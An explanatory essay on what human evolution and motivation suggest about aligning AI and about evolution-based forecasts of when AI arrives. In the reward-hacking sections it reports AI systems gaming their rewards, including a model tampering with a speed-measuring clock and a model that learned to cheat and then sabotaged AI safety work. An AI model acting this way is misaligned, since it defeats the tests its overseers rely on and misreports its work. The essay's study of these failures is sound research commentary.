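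In *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (2019), Kevin Hall and colleagues measured how much more people eat when their food is ultra-processed. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks, eating ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for two. The meals offered on both diets had the same calories, sugar, fat and fibre, and people ate as much as they liked. On the ultra-processed diet they ate about 500 kilocalories a day more and gained 0.9 kilograms. They lost the same amount on the unprocessed diet. Because the meals were matched for sugar and fat, something else about the ultra-processed food must have led people to overeat.

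### Have people escaped from natural selection?

Contraception reduces reproductive fitness much more than junk food does. It lets people satisfy the sex drive without having children, and the world average has fallen from about five children per woman in the 1960s to a little over two. South Korea's average was 0.72 in 2023. At that rate, each generation would be about a third the size of the one before.

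Soares argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (So8res, 2022) that people don't pursue fitness as a goal. In the comments, Ben Pace suggests testing this by asking what a woman would do if she cared only about fitness. She has hundreds of thousands of eggs, and doctors can remove them, store them and implant the resulting embryos in other women. She would spend her fortune on this and might have thousands of children, but hardly anyone wants to do so. Rob Bensinger adds that a fitness maximizer would happily raise many poor, miserable children if that led to more grandchildren, whereas real parents find the idea revolting.

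Shoshannah Tekofsky replies that a woman who tried Pace's scheme would face a severe backlash, which might also harm her children's prospects. She also thinks evolution is only temporarily lagging behind birth control, which newly selects for people who want children for their own sake. She expects their descendants to predominate within a few generations.

A rough calculation shows how long that could take. Breeders predict the change in a trait over one generation with the formula

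R = h²S,

where h² is the share of the variation that comes from inherited differences, and S is how far parents differ from the average person when each parent counts once per child. Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated in 2015 that common genetic differences account for about 10% of the variation in how many children women have. If the average is 1.6 children with a standard deviation of 1.2, then S is 1.2²/1.6, or 0.9, and R is 0.09 children per generation. The average would take about six generations to climb back to 2.1, and only if nothing else changed. Birth rates fell much faster than that, so selection is unlikely to catch up while societies keep changing at their present speed.

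Natural selection still acts on humans. David Attenborough told *The Guardian* that people had put a halt to it, but the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth disagreed in *We are not the boss of natural selection. It is unpwnable*. Even when child mortality is low, selection continues as long as some people have more children than others for partly inherited reasons.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, goes further in *Have We Really Forsaken Natural Selection?* (2023). She says that natural selection, understood broadly, favours whatever is good at continuing to exist, and that humanity is doing very well by that standard and might even spread to other galaxies. She thinks this success would be surprising if human drives were just a collection of urges suited to the world of 200,000 years ago.

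Her point usefully corrects the idea that people have simply broken free of evolution. Eight billion of us are alive, and most adults still become parents. But selection among genes depends on *relative* success, and a gene can spread through a population that is heading for extinction. The species' survival is therefore a different objective from an individual's inclusive fitness. Almost any goal also gives people a reason to stay alive and gather resources, so human survival is weak evidence that human drives still track fitness.

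In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala questions whether fitness was ever a target. He argues that selection favours particular traits in particular places, and that fitness measures how strongly it does so. A taste for sweetness was one such trait, and people still have it. His alternative title claims that evolution suggests "robust rather than fragile generalization". That fairly describes the drives, which have hardly changed, but they now affect the number of descendants very differently. Measured by number of descendants, the human motivation system is now far from optimal.

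### Wanting without liking

Rats stick out their tongues and lick their lips when they enjoy a taste, and gape and shake their heads when they dislike it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge used these reactions to measure pleasure separately from effort. In 1989 he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' forebrains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without a feeding tube. Yet they still licked their lips as much as ever when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths.

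The reverse also happens. In *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher "Wanting" But Not "Liking" for Sweet Rewards* (2003), Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues studied mutant mice with extra dopamine between their neurons. The mice ran to a sweet reward more directly than normal mice but showed no more pleasure when they tasted it. Berridge concludes that *wanting*, which makes an animal pursue a reward, and *liking*, the pleasure of getting it, depend on partly separate brain systems.

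The separation can be good design. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, before they had tasted salt in their new state. A simple value function would still have rated the lever as bad, because its ratings change only with new experience. The rats' brains combined what they had learned with what their bodies now needed.

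Addiction shows how badly the separation can serve a person's welfare. David Redish proposed an explanation in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), based on the temporal-difference error. Normally the error shrinks to zero once a reward is fully expected, and learning stops. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whatever the person expected. If D is the size of that surge, the error becomes

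δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D),

which can never fall below D. With D at 0.2 and a learner that corrects half of each error, every dose adds at least 0.1 to the estimated value of taking the drug, without end.

The theory predicts that animals shouldn't show blocking with cocaine, because the drug always counts as a surprise and so should always teach them something about a new cue. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this with rats in 2007 and found blocking anyway. Redish's formula is therefore too simple, although drugs may still distort learning in a less extreme way.

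Evidence from people also suggests that wanting can outlast liking. In 1991 Richard Lamb and colleagues let a few former heroin users press a lever for injections. The men kept pressing it for a dose of morphine so low that they reported no effect, but not for salt water. Outside the laboratory, though, circumstances matter a great deal. Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam and found that only about 5% became addicted again within ten months of coming home, which suggests that addiction had not permanently damaged most of the soldiers' reward systems.

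### Is impatience a mistake?

Offered $100 today or $120 in a week, many people take the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $120 in 37, many of the same people would wait the extra week. Psychologists describe this with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward A after a delay of t days feels worth

A / (1 + kt).

If k is 0.05, $120 in a week feels like $89 today, so a person would choose $100 today instead. If both rewards are delayed by another 30 days, the $120 feels like $42 and the $100 like $40, so she would choose the $120. She will promise herself to wait for the larger reward, then change her mind when the $100 becomes available.

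Some impatience is sensible, because a promised reward may never arrive. Peter Sozou showed in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998) that a careful reasoner could even arrive at the same curve. If the daily risk of losing the reward is constant but unknown, and the possible risks follow an exponential distribution with an average of k, the chance that the reward survives t days is exactly 1/(1 + kt).

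Sozou's argument explains the shape of the discount curve but not why people abandon a plan to wait. After 30 days without a loss, the reasoner should conclude that the risk is probably low. The larger reward then has a 2.5/2.85, or 88%, chance of surviving another week. That makes it worth about $105, more than the $100 she could take now, so she should keep waiting. If she takes the $100, she makes a mistake even by the standard that justified her impatience.

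Children wait longer for people who have proved reliable. In *Rational Snacking* (2013), Celeste Kidd and colleagues had an adult promise 28 young children better art supplies, then either bring them or return with only an apology. Each child was then offered one marshmallow immediately or two after a wait. Those who had met the reliable adult waited an average of 12 minutes, and the others 3. So a single test of patience may measure a child's trust as much as her self-control, and this is probably also true of tests given to many adults who have learned that savings disappear.

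### Lost wallets and unchecked power

Natural selection favours caring for relatives. William Hamilton's rule says that a gene for helping spreads if rb > c, where c is the helper's loss of offspring, b is the recipient's gain and r is how closely they are related. Dying to save two brothers or eight cousins just breaks even. Under this rule, selection does not favour helping a stranger who will never return the favour.

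Many people help strangers anyway. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other public places in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner about 40% of the time when the wallet contained no money and 51% of the time when it contained about $13. In the three countries where the researchers also tried about $94, the figure rose to 72%. Members of the public surveyed had expected fewer returns when there was more money, and economists had on average expected little difference. The temptation was small and the staff were at work, but the pattern is hard to explain if people care only about gain.

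Humans also commit over 400,000 homicides a year. About 1% of adults qualify as psychopaths on the strictest common test, which measures callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. Linda Mealey argued in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995) that selection may keep a few such people in every population, because cheats do well as long as they are rare enough for others to remain trusting. If she is right, psychopathy can succeed by the standard of natural selection even though it harms other people.

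Power makes ordinary people less considerate too. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues put people in charge of a group's pay and let them take more for themselves by shrinking the group's total. Leaders with more followers and more freedom to choose did this more often, and being honest at the start protected leaders only for a while. People also have almost complete power over farm animals, and kill roughly 80 billion land animals a year for food. But some people give up meat out of concern for animals, which can't reward or punish them.

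### What should an AI designer copy?

AI researchers care about this record because they face a similar problem, *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the goals people want it to. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell says evolution "approximately solved" alignment on two levels. It balanced the drive for power and options against the need to reproduce, and it produced empathy and love, which lead people to help those who share their genes. He notes that people who fail to reproduce are "typically rare" because selection removes them. He thinks engineers can do better than evolution did.

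That last claim fits the past better than the present, since about a fifth of women in many rich countries have no children. The larger difficulty is that selection reached its approximate solution by discarding an enormous number of failures. Cannell wants engineers to discard the failures in simulated worlds. In the final test, an agent that has won supreme power would choose between keeping it and giving up its life to bring everyone else back. He adds that the agents mustn't suspect they are being tested, so they should grow up without even the concept of a computer. Today's leading models learn about computers from internet text, so his plan would require building a different kind of system from the start.

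Cannell proposes that the finished agent try to empower people, meaning to increase their options. Byrnes objects in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* that people want options in order to use them up on things like friendship and fun, which the agent would have a reason to prevent. Cannell answers that the agent could aim to maximise people's power in a particular year, such as 2048, and not care what they did with it in 2049. Byrnes accepts that this solves the specific problem, but he still expects friendship and empowerment to conflict in a strange enough future. A clever system of contracts might empower people more than trust does, and an agent that cared only about their power would then replace trust with contracts. Like the beetle that pursues bottles, the agent would be pursuing a substitute for what matters, and it would be far better at finding substitutes.

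Byrnes starts from human social drives but doesn't want to copy all of them. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes four. *Sympathy Reward* makes a friend's pleasure feel good, and *Approval Reward* makes it feel good when a friend thinks well of you. The other two reverse these for enemies, so people enjoy an enemy's suffering and look for fights. A programmer could leave those two out.

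The remaining drives, sympathy and approval, each carry a risk. An agent with sympathy alone might strap everyone to a table and drip heroin into them, because it would care only about pleasure. The desire for approval should counteract this by making the agent proud of being honest and respecting people's wishes. But Byrnes worries that this desire works in people partly because they might get caught. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. A system far more capable than people might have no reason to expect to be caught. The agent must also sympathize with the right things. It could ignore humans as most people ignore bacteria, or spend its resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

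He argues both sides of the worry about power. He says people can take pride in how they would look to a fictional hero, even though the hero can't catch them misbehaving, and he cites Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's leader for three decades, as someone who stayed fairly humble. But he also says people often go astray without real social contact. The experiment with leaders supports the pessimistic view, at least for human drives as they are. He says programmers may be able to change whatever makes people need regular checks, but he isn't sure.

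Turner and his colleague Quintin Pope drew a more hopeful lesson in 2022. They argued that humans are the only known general intelligences with values, so researchers can study the real process by which a child comes to care about dogs or strangers. People who care about animals show that a mind can care about beings with far less power than itself.

But knowing that such a mind is possible doesn't tell us how to build one. In the discussion under *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, one participant wants researchers to work out why we trust some people instead of treating it as a mystery. Another replies that nobody would let children or chimpanzees supervise an AI, which suggests that inborn kindness is a long way from adult morality. Both are right, and the second point means that the research Turner and Pope want is much harder, because it has to explain upbringing as well as drives.

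### Is evolution a warning?

Yudkowsky and Soares read the human case the other way in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" uses evolution as a cautionary tale, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. As the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), knowing how selection or training shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances. Nobody could easily have predicted that a process rewarding reproduction would lead to ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. Likewise, an AI trained to be friendly might be friendly only while conditions stay the same.

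Pope (2023) rejects the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, arguing that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by adjusting genes, and that each brain then learned its values from scratch. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one. Someone born today is therefore a fresh training run in a new environment, and we should expect her to turn out differently from a hunter-gatherer. The analogy would hold only if a hunter-gatherer had finished learning and then moved to a city. Pope adds that our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so no reward could have attached to it. Language models do learn what people value, and their training directly adjusts the resulting behaviour.

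In a comment on So8res's post, James Payor answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that ordinary training is blind too. It keeps whatever small change improves the score, with no separate part of the network labelled "values" to adjust. He also thinks our ancestors did have a rough idea of fitness, in the form of a family's power and number of descendants.

Pope is right that contraception is a poor model of a trained system in a new situation, but researchers have produced a similar failure in a trained system. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which in training had earned the same reward as getting the coin.

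So Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion can be true even if their analogy is bad. The analogy can't show how often such failures happen or how severe they are, which is why *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes their book for offering no theory that data could refute. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests a better approach, which is to look at how trained AI systems behave, since even poor evidence of that kind is more useful than a comparison with evolution.

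### When the score is the reward

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, crashing and catching fire. It scored about 20% more than human players and never finished the race. This is *reward hacking*, in which a learner increases its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The beetle on the bottle behaves similarly, except that it produces no offspring, while the agent did earn the points it was trained to earn.

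Language models now do this on programming tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3, when asked to speed up a program, sometimes tampered with the clock that measured the speed. Reward hacking appeared in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks and in 30% on another, where the model could generally see how the scoring worked.

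Cheating also makes a model's ability hard to measure, because the result depends on how the evaluator counts the cheating. If a model solves 50 tasks out of 100 honestly and cheats on another 20, its success rate is 70% if the evaluator counts the cheating as success, 50% if they count it as failure, and 62.5% if they leave those tasks out.

Reward hacking also bears on Pope's argument that no sensible developer would train a system on a reward that leaves out what people want. A reward for passing tests does leave out part of it, because the developer wants a program that works and the tests are only a proxy for that. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage work on AI safety. When they told the model during training that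 cheating was acceptable there, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. This suggests that what a system learns from a reward depends on more than the reward itself, as it does with children.

### Counting human and machine failures

People cheat as well. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 experiments in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), most of which asked people to report something only they could see, such as the roll of a die, and paid more for some answers. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Comparing this figure with the 30% for o3 doesn't show whether people or the model are more honest.

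The numbers are hard to compare, though, because the figure for people is a share of the money and the figure for o3 is a share of the runs. Evaluators often choose tasks on which cheating is easy or tempting, and o3's rate differed more than fortyfold between two sets of tasks. Human rates also depend on the test, and several times as many people count as psychopaths under looser criteria as under the strictest. A model may also behave better if it detects that it is being tested, as people do when they think someone is watching.

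People also get outside help in behaving well. The wallets went to staff with managers and reputations, in countries with courts. According to *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, AI systems can solve expert-level problems but fail in unintuitive ways, and the norms and institutions that restrain people don't yet restrain AI. Comparing people with AI systems therefore tests the surrounding society as well as the motivation system. Comparing a model with people who expect no consequences would be fairer, but researchers can't ethically give volunteers a real chance to do serious harm.

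A model that failed only as often as people do could still be more dangerous, because its copies share the same weaknesses. Human failings vary, so a dishonest clerk usually has honest colleagues who may notice, but a situation that misleads one copy of a model is likely to mislead the others. If a model handled a billion tasks a day and did something seriously wrong in one out of 10,000, there would be 100,000 incidents a day, and a test of 1,000 tasks would miss the problem about nine times out of ten.

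## Can engineers do in years what took evolution hundreds of millions?

Without foresight, natural selection produced a species that designs aircraft and proves theorems. Because engineers can plan ahead, many people expect them to build a machine as intelligent as a person in far less time than the roughly 600 million years evolution took to get from the first neurons to humans.

### If a blind process could do it

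In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution could do this, people can probably do it too within centuries. He allows that a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest could stop them.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. One reason to accept it is that evolution had no goal of producing intelligence and no foresight, and every intermediate creature had to survive and reproduce. Shulman adds that people have fairly easily done some things that are hard for evolution, such as controlling fire, flying faster than sound and splitting the atom. But Chalmers admits that evolution may have needed a history too complicated to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. He also notes that by 2010 every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, usually after its pioneers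 had promised quick success.

The argument so far shows only that machines can match people. To go further, Chalmers needs AI to come from an *extendible* method, one that engineers can easily improve to get a more intelligent system. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron may not qualify, because a better simulation is just a more faithful copy, but a learning program probably does. Chalmers finds it implausible that people are already at the limit of possible intelligence, or at a local optimum with no easy way up. It would be quite a coincidence for the limit to lie exactly where evolution had got to, unless selection had pushed brains up against it, and the need for food and the difficulty of childbirth seem to have stopped brains growing before that.

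*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of the argument from evolution. One is that intelligence can't be extremely hard to produce, because a blind search produced it. The other is that engineers could run a similar search on a fast enough computer. Both assume that evolution was reasonably likely to succeed, and its success is much weaker evidence of this than it looks.

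### The planet we would see either way

Because of an *observer selection effect*, people can't work out how likely human-level intelligence is to evolve merely from having evolved themselves. Everyone who wonders about the odds lives on a planet where it happened, whether it happens on most planets that have life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar evolved on only 1% of planets like ours, the chance of finding it on Earth would be 1%, compared with 100% if it evolved on all of them. Finding sonar in bats and dolphins therefore multiplies the odds of the second possibility over the first by a hundred. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because nobody is around to observe the planets that lack it.

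Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. In one example, a coin toss determines how many people exist. If it lands heads, ten people exist, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand exist, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in room 7. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. This favours tails by a hundred to one, which cancels the first effect and makes the odds even.

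If intelligence evolves easily, there are far more people in our position, so the second rule favours easy evolution by something like 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to one, which no fossil evidence could outweigh. But under the same rule, you would also be certain that the universe contains infinitely many people like you, as long as you gave that idea any chance to begin with. Shulman and Bostrom understand why someone would object to this, so they also consider the argument under the first rule alone.

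### Clever octopuses and stubborn locks

Their revised argument relies on evidence from other lineages. Humans would find intelligence among their own ancestors however unlikely it was to evolve, but they could have existed without finding it in octopuses, crows and elephants. Since evolution also produced good memories and tool use in those lineages, it probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get that far from a worm with a simple nervous system.

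Luck could still have played a part early or late in evolution. The worm may have had an unusually promising nervous system, as Shulman suggested, or the last stretch from a crow's abilities to a person's may be the hard part. The lack of other living species with human-level intelligence is only weak evidence that the last stretch is hard, because the first species to get there tends to take over, and ours has already outlived its closest relatives.

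The second part of the repair uses dates. Imagine that people have an hour to open several locks by trying combinations at random, and that you hear only from those who succeed. Some of the locks would normally take years. The successful people opened them within the hour anyway, so their times reveal almost nothing about which locks were hardest. The time they had left is more informative. If there are n very hard locks, the chance of opening them all within time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among those who finish by the deadline T, the share who finish by t is therefore

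(t/T)ⁿ.

The Earth should be habitable for roughly 5.5 billion years in total, with about 1.1 billion left, so people appeared about 80% of the way through. The table shows how unusual that timing would be if intelligence required n steps that were each unlikely to happen in the time available.

| Hard steps | Share of civilisations that would appear this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
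| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

The dates are consistent with a handful of improbable steps, but not with a hundred. Several of these steps may be irrelevant to engineers, who don't have to reinvent life or the complex cell. Few are likely to be recent. If there were seven, with the last one recent and the rest scattered at random, the chance that any of the other six falls within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.8%.

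The dates also count against intelligence being very easy to evolve. Brandon Carter, the physicist who began this line of reasoning, pointed out that if it were, intelligence would usually have appeared much earlier in a planet's life.

Shulman and Bostrom mention one kind of luck that the method can't detect. If simple nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but nearly all are of a kind that can't evolve into intelligent ones, and the first kind to appear crowds out the rest, then intelligence would be very rare. On the few planets that had it, though, the steps in its evolution would have ordinary dates. Engineers could get stuck in a similar way, though they can abandon a bad design and start again.

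So the repaired argument rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. It provides no evidence about how well designed the result is, since intelligence could have a clumsy design even if it was very unlikely to evolve.

### How much calculation did evolution do?

The version of the argument in which engineers rerun evolution also needs enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much by counting neurons:

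1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. Most have only a few thousand neurons, but Shulman and Bostrom generously give each one as many as a fruit fly, 10⁵. That makes 10²⁴.
2. They multiply by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons.
3. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of its life. A highly detailed one takes up to 10¹⁰, and a model that lumps neurons together might need only 1 per neuron.
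4. To get through a billion years in one, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life.

They conclude that the computer would need to perform 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The low end looks like a mistake, because 10²⁵ neurons at 1 operation per second each, sped up 10⁹ times, come to 10³⁴. Over a year, the corrected range is 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

Ajeya Cotra made the better-known estimate in 2020, in a report for Open Philanthropy on when AI might transform the world. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumes that our average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm and did 10,000 operations per second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at once. The total is

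10¹⁶ × 10⁴ × 10²¹ = 10⁴¹ operations.

On her figures, all the nematode worms alive today do slightly more calculation than all 7 billion human brains. Her total is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but the agreement is a weak check because tiny animals whose neurons do very little account for most of both estimates.

Sempere objects that Cotra's estimate includes animals' neurons but not their environment. An animal's neurons respond to what it sees and touches, so a computer would have to simulate that too, just as a Go program has to keep track of the board. Nobody knows how detailed the simulated environment would have to be. Sempere gives the example of the video game Minecraft, which needs around 500 billion operations per second. If each of Cotra's 10²¹ animals had its own environment that needed this much computation, the environments would need 50 million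 times as much computation as the brains.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that an engineer who wants intelligence doesn't have to recreate the Cambrian sea. An artificial world that is full of puzzles and takes little computation to simulate might select for intelligence much faster. They also list ways in which evolution was inefficient. For example, most selection had nothing to do with intelligence, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring.

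Ahuja and Schmidt's draft, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, uses energy to limit the estimate of evolution's total computation. Computation takes energy and the Sun supplied a limited amount, so they convert an energy budget into operations at the efficiency of a human brain or body. This gives upper limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations, both below Cotra's central estimate. The limits depend heavily on how much of the Sun's energy they count. At Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a 20-watt brain, all the sunlight that reached the Earth over the course of evolution could have powered about 10⁴⁷ operations, so Ahuja and Schmidt seem to count only a small part of it.

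### Twenty years, or twelve?

It is hard to picture 10⁴¹ operations. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ was about as large as any that outsiders had estimated by 2025, and evolution's total is 2 × 10¹⁴ times that. If the largest run grows fivefold every year, the wait is

log(2 × 10¹⁴) / log 5 ≈ 20 years.

If engineers can search a million times more efficiently than evolution did, they need only 10³⁵ operations, and the wait falls to about 12 years.

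Neither number is a forecast, most obviously because of the cost. Suppose the first run costs $500 million and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed. The run at the end of 12 years would then cost about 30 times the world's annual output, and the run at the end of 20 years would cost over 3 million times that output. Fivefold growth has to stop long before costs reach those levels.

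The million is also a round number. Shulman and Bostrom say a cleverer search could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they know of no good way to tell which. With savings of 15 orders of magnitude, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ would already be big enough. If evolution on Earth was lucky, a single rerun would usually fail, however much computing power it had.

Cotra assumed that growth would slow down, which makes a large difference. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that, in her model, the chance of being able to afford as much computation as evolution used doesn't reach 50% until about 2090. It then stays at about 50%, because by then the gains she assumed from better algorithms and cheaper chips have run out.

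### Must anyone rerun evolution?

Byrnes thinks that comparing engineers with evolution is a mistake. In *Against Evolution as an Analogy for How Humans Will Create AGI* (2021), he compares the genome to the program that a machine-learning engineer writes, and a person's lifetime of learning to running that program. Evolution had to find the genome by trial and error over countless lifetimes, whereas engineers write their program themselves and may leave a few settings to an automatic search. People wrote backpropagation and the transformer this way, although automated methods have since found a few learning rules.

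If Byrnes is right, evolution's 10⁴¹ operations are mostly irrelevant. An engineer who knew the right program would need only enough computation for one lifetime of learning. But the objection doesn't by itself imply an earlier date, because nobody can calculate how long people will take to think of the right program.

Cotra's report covers both possibilities. She used six *anchors*, which are guesses about how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" system, one whose effects would rival those of the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarises them as follows.

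| What training resembles | Operations (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human life up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network that learns from feedback over weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
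| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six were far too low. Then she estimated when somebody could afford each amount and combined the answers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI should arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use power so differently. He thinks counting the brain's operations doesn't help either, because the number a machine needs depends on its algorithm, and a discovery can change that suddenly. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

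Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful because it gives a range instead of a date. That is a sensible use, but the top of the range is less certain than it looks, because the total computation evolution used would be a true upper limit only if Earth wasn't especially lucky and simulating the environment took little computation.

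Cannell replies to Yudkowsky that biological quantities do constrain the date when machines could match the brain, if the brain is efficient. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that a machine can't match an efficient brain until its hardware is nearly as good, which for conventional chips means near the end of their improvement. If the brain were very wasteful, a clever programmer might match it on much worse hardware, and the date would have little to do with biology. So Cannell and Yudkowsky disagree about dates largely because they disagree about how efficient the brain is. But a data centre can use more energy than a brain, so to constrain the date Cannell would need to show that the brain's *algorithms* are near-optimal, which doesn't follow from its synapses being efficient.

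### Albatrosses and jumbo jets

Cotra also had to decide how well engineers do compared with nature. Thirty-two years at 10¹⁵ operations per second is 10²⁴ operations, but the median for her first anchor is 10²⁸. According to Epoch AI, one reason for the gap is that human-made things in other fields are generally less efficient than their natural counterparts.

When the research group AI Impacts compared flying animals and aircraft in 2020 by the energy they use to cover a distance, the ranking depended on whether the comparison took account of weight. In rough figures, a wandering albatross weighs about 9 kilograms and uses perhaps 40 watts to travel at 13 metres per second, while a loaded Boeing 747 weighs about 350 tonnes and burns some 10 kilograms of fuel per kilometre.

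| | Albatross | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per kilojoule | 300 metres | 2 millimetres |
| Weight that one joule carries a metre | 3 kilograms | 0.8 kilograms |
| Speed | 13 metres per second | 250 metres per second |

The albatross is over 100,000 times as energy-efficient as the aircraft per kilometre, but only about four times as efficient per kilogram moved one kilometre. Much of that remaining advantage comes from taking energy from the wind. The aircraft is much faster and can carry 400 people to Sydney. Both designs are on the Pareto frontier for these three measures.

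Aircraft were faster than a diving peregrine falcon by 1923, twenty years after the Wright brothers' first flight. A century later, airliners still use more energy than an albatross for each kilogram they move, because airlines want speed and can buy fuel.

An ordinary solar panel turns about 20% of the energy in the sunlight that falls on it into electricity, while a typical crop stores about 1%. But the crop grows from a seed, repairs itself and makes more seeds, whereas a panel has to be made in a factory.

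These comparisons are a reason to expect machines to surpass people unevenly. Engineers build what customers will pay for, so a machine could learn far more than any person while using a thousand times the power. That would refute the strongest claim of near-optimality, but not the claim that the brain is on the frontier.

### Two years of progress in one

By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the design work, which the evolutionary argument assumes is done by human engineers. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how observers interpreted AI's growing part in research. Some saw it as a sign that full automation was coming and might greatly speed up progress. Others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

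The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test scores, computing, staffing and surveys, including data on three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's conclusion that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Its best guess, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors, which do the same in turn.

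The finding has serious limits. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about the 80%. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tests also had clear right answers, unlike much real research.

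Anthropic's employees reported a far bigger effect. Those who used its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This could be compatible with a doubling of overall progress. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, then

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2,

and the whole job would go about twice as fast. But people are poor judges of their own speed. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster when they were in fact 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, though nobody has shown that people have become better at judging them.

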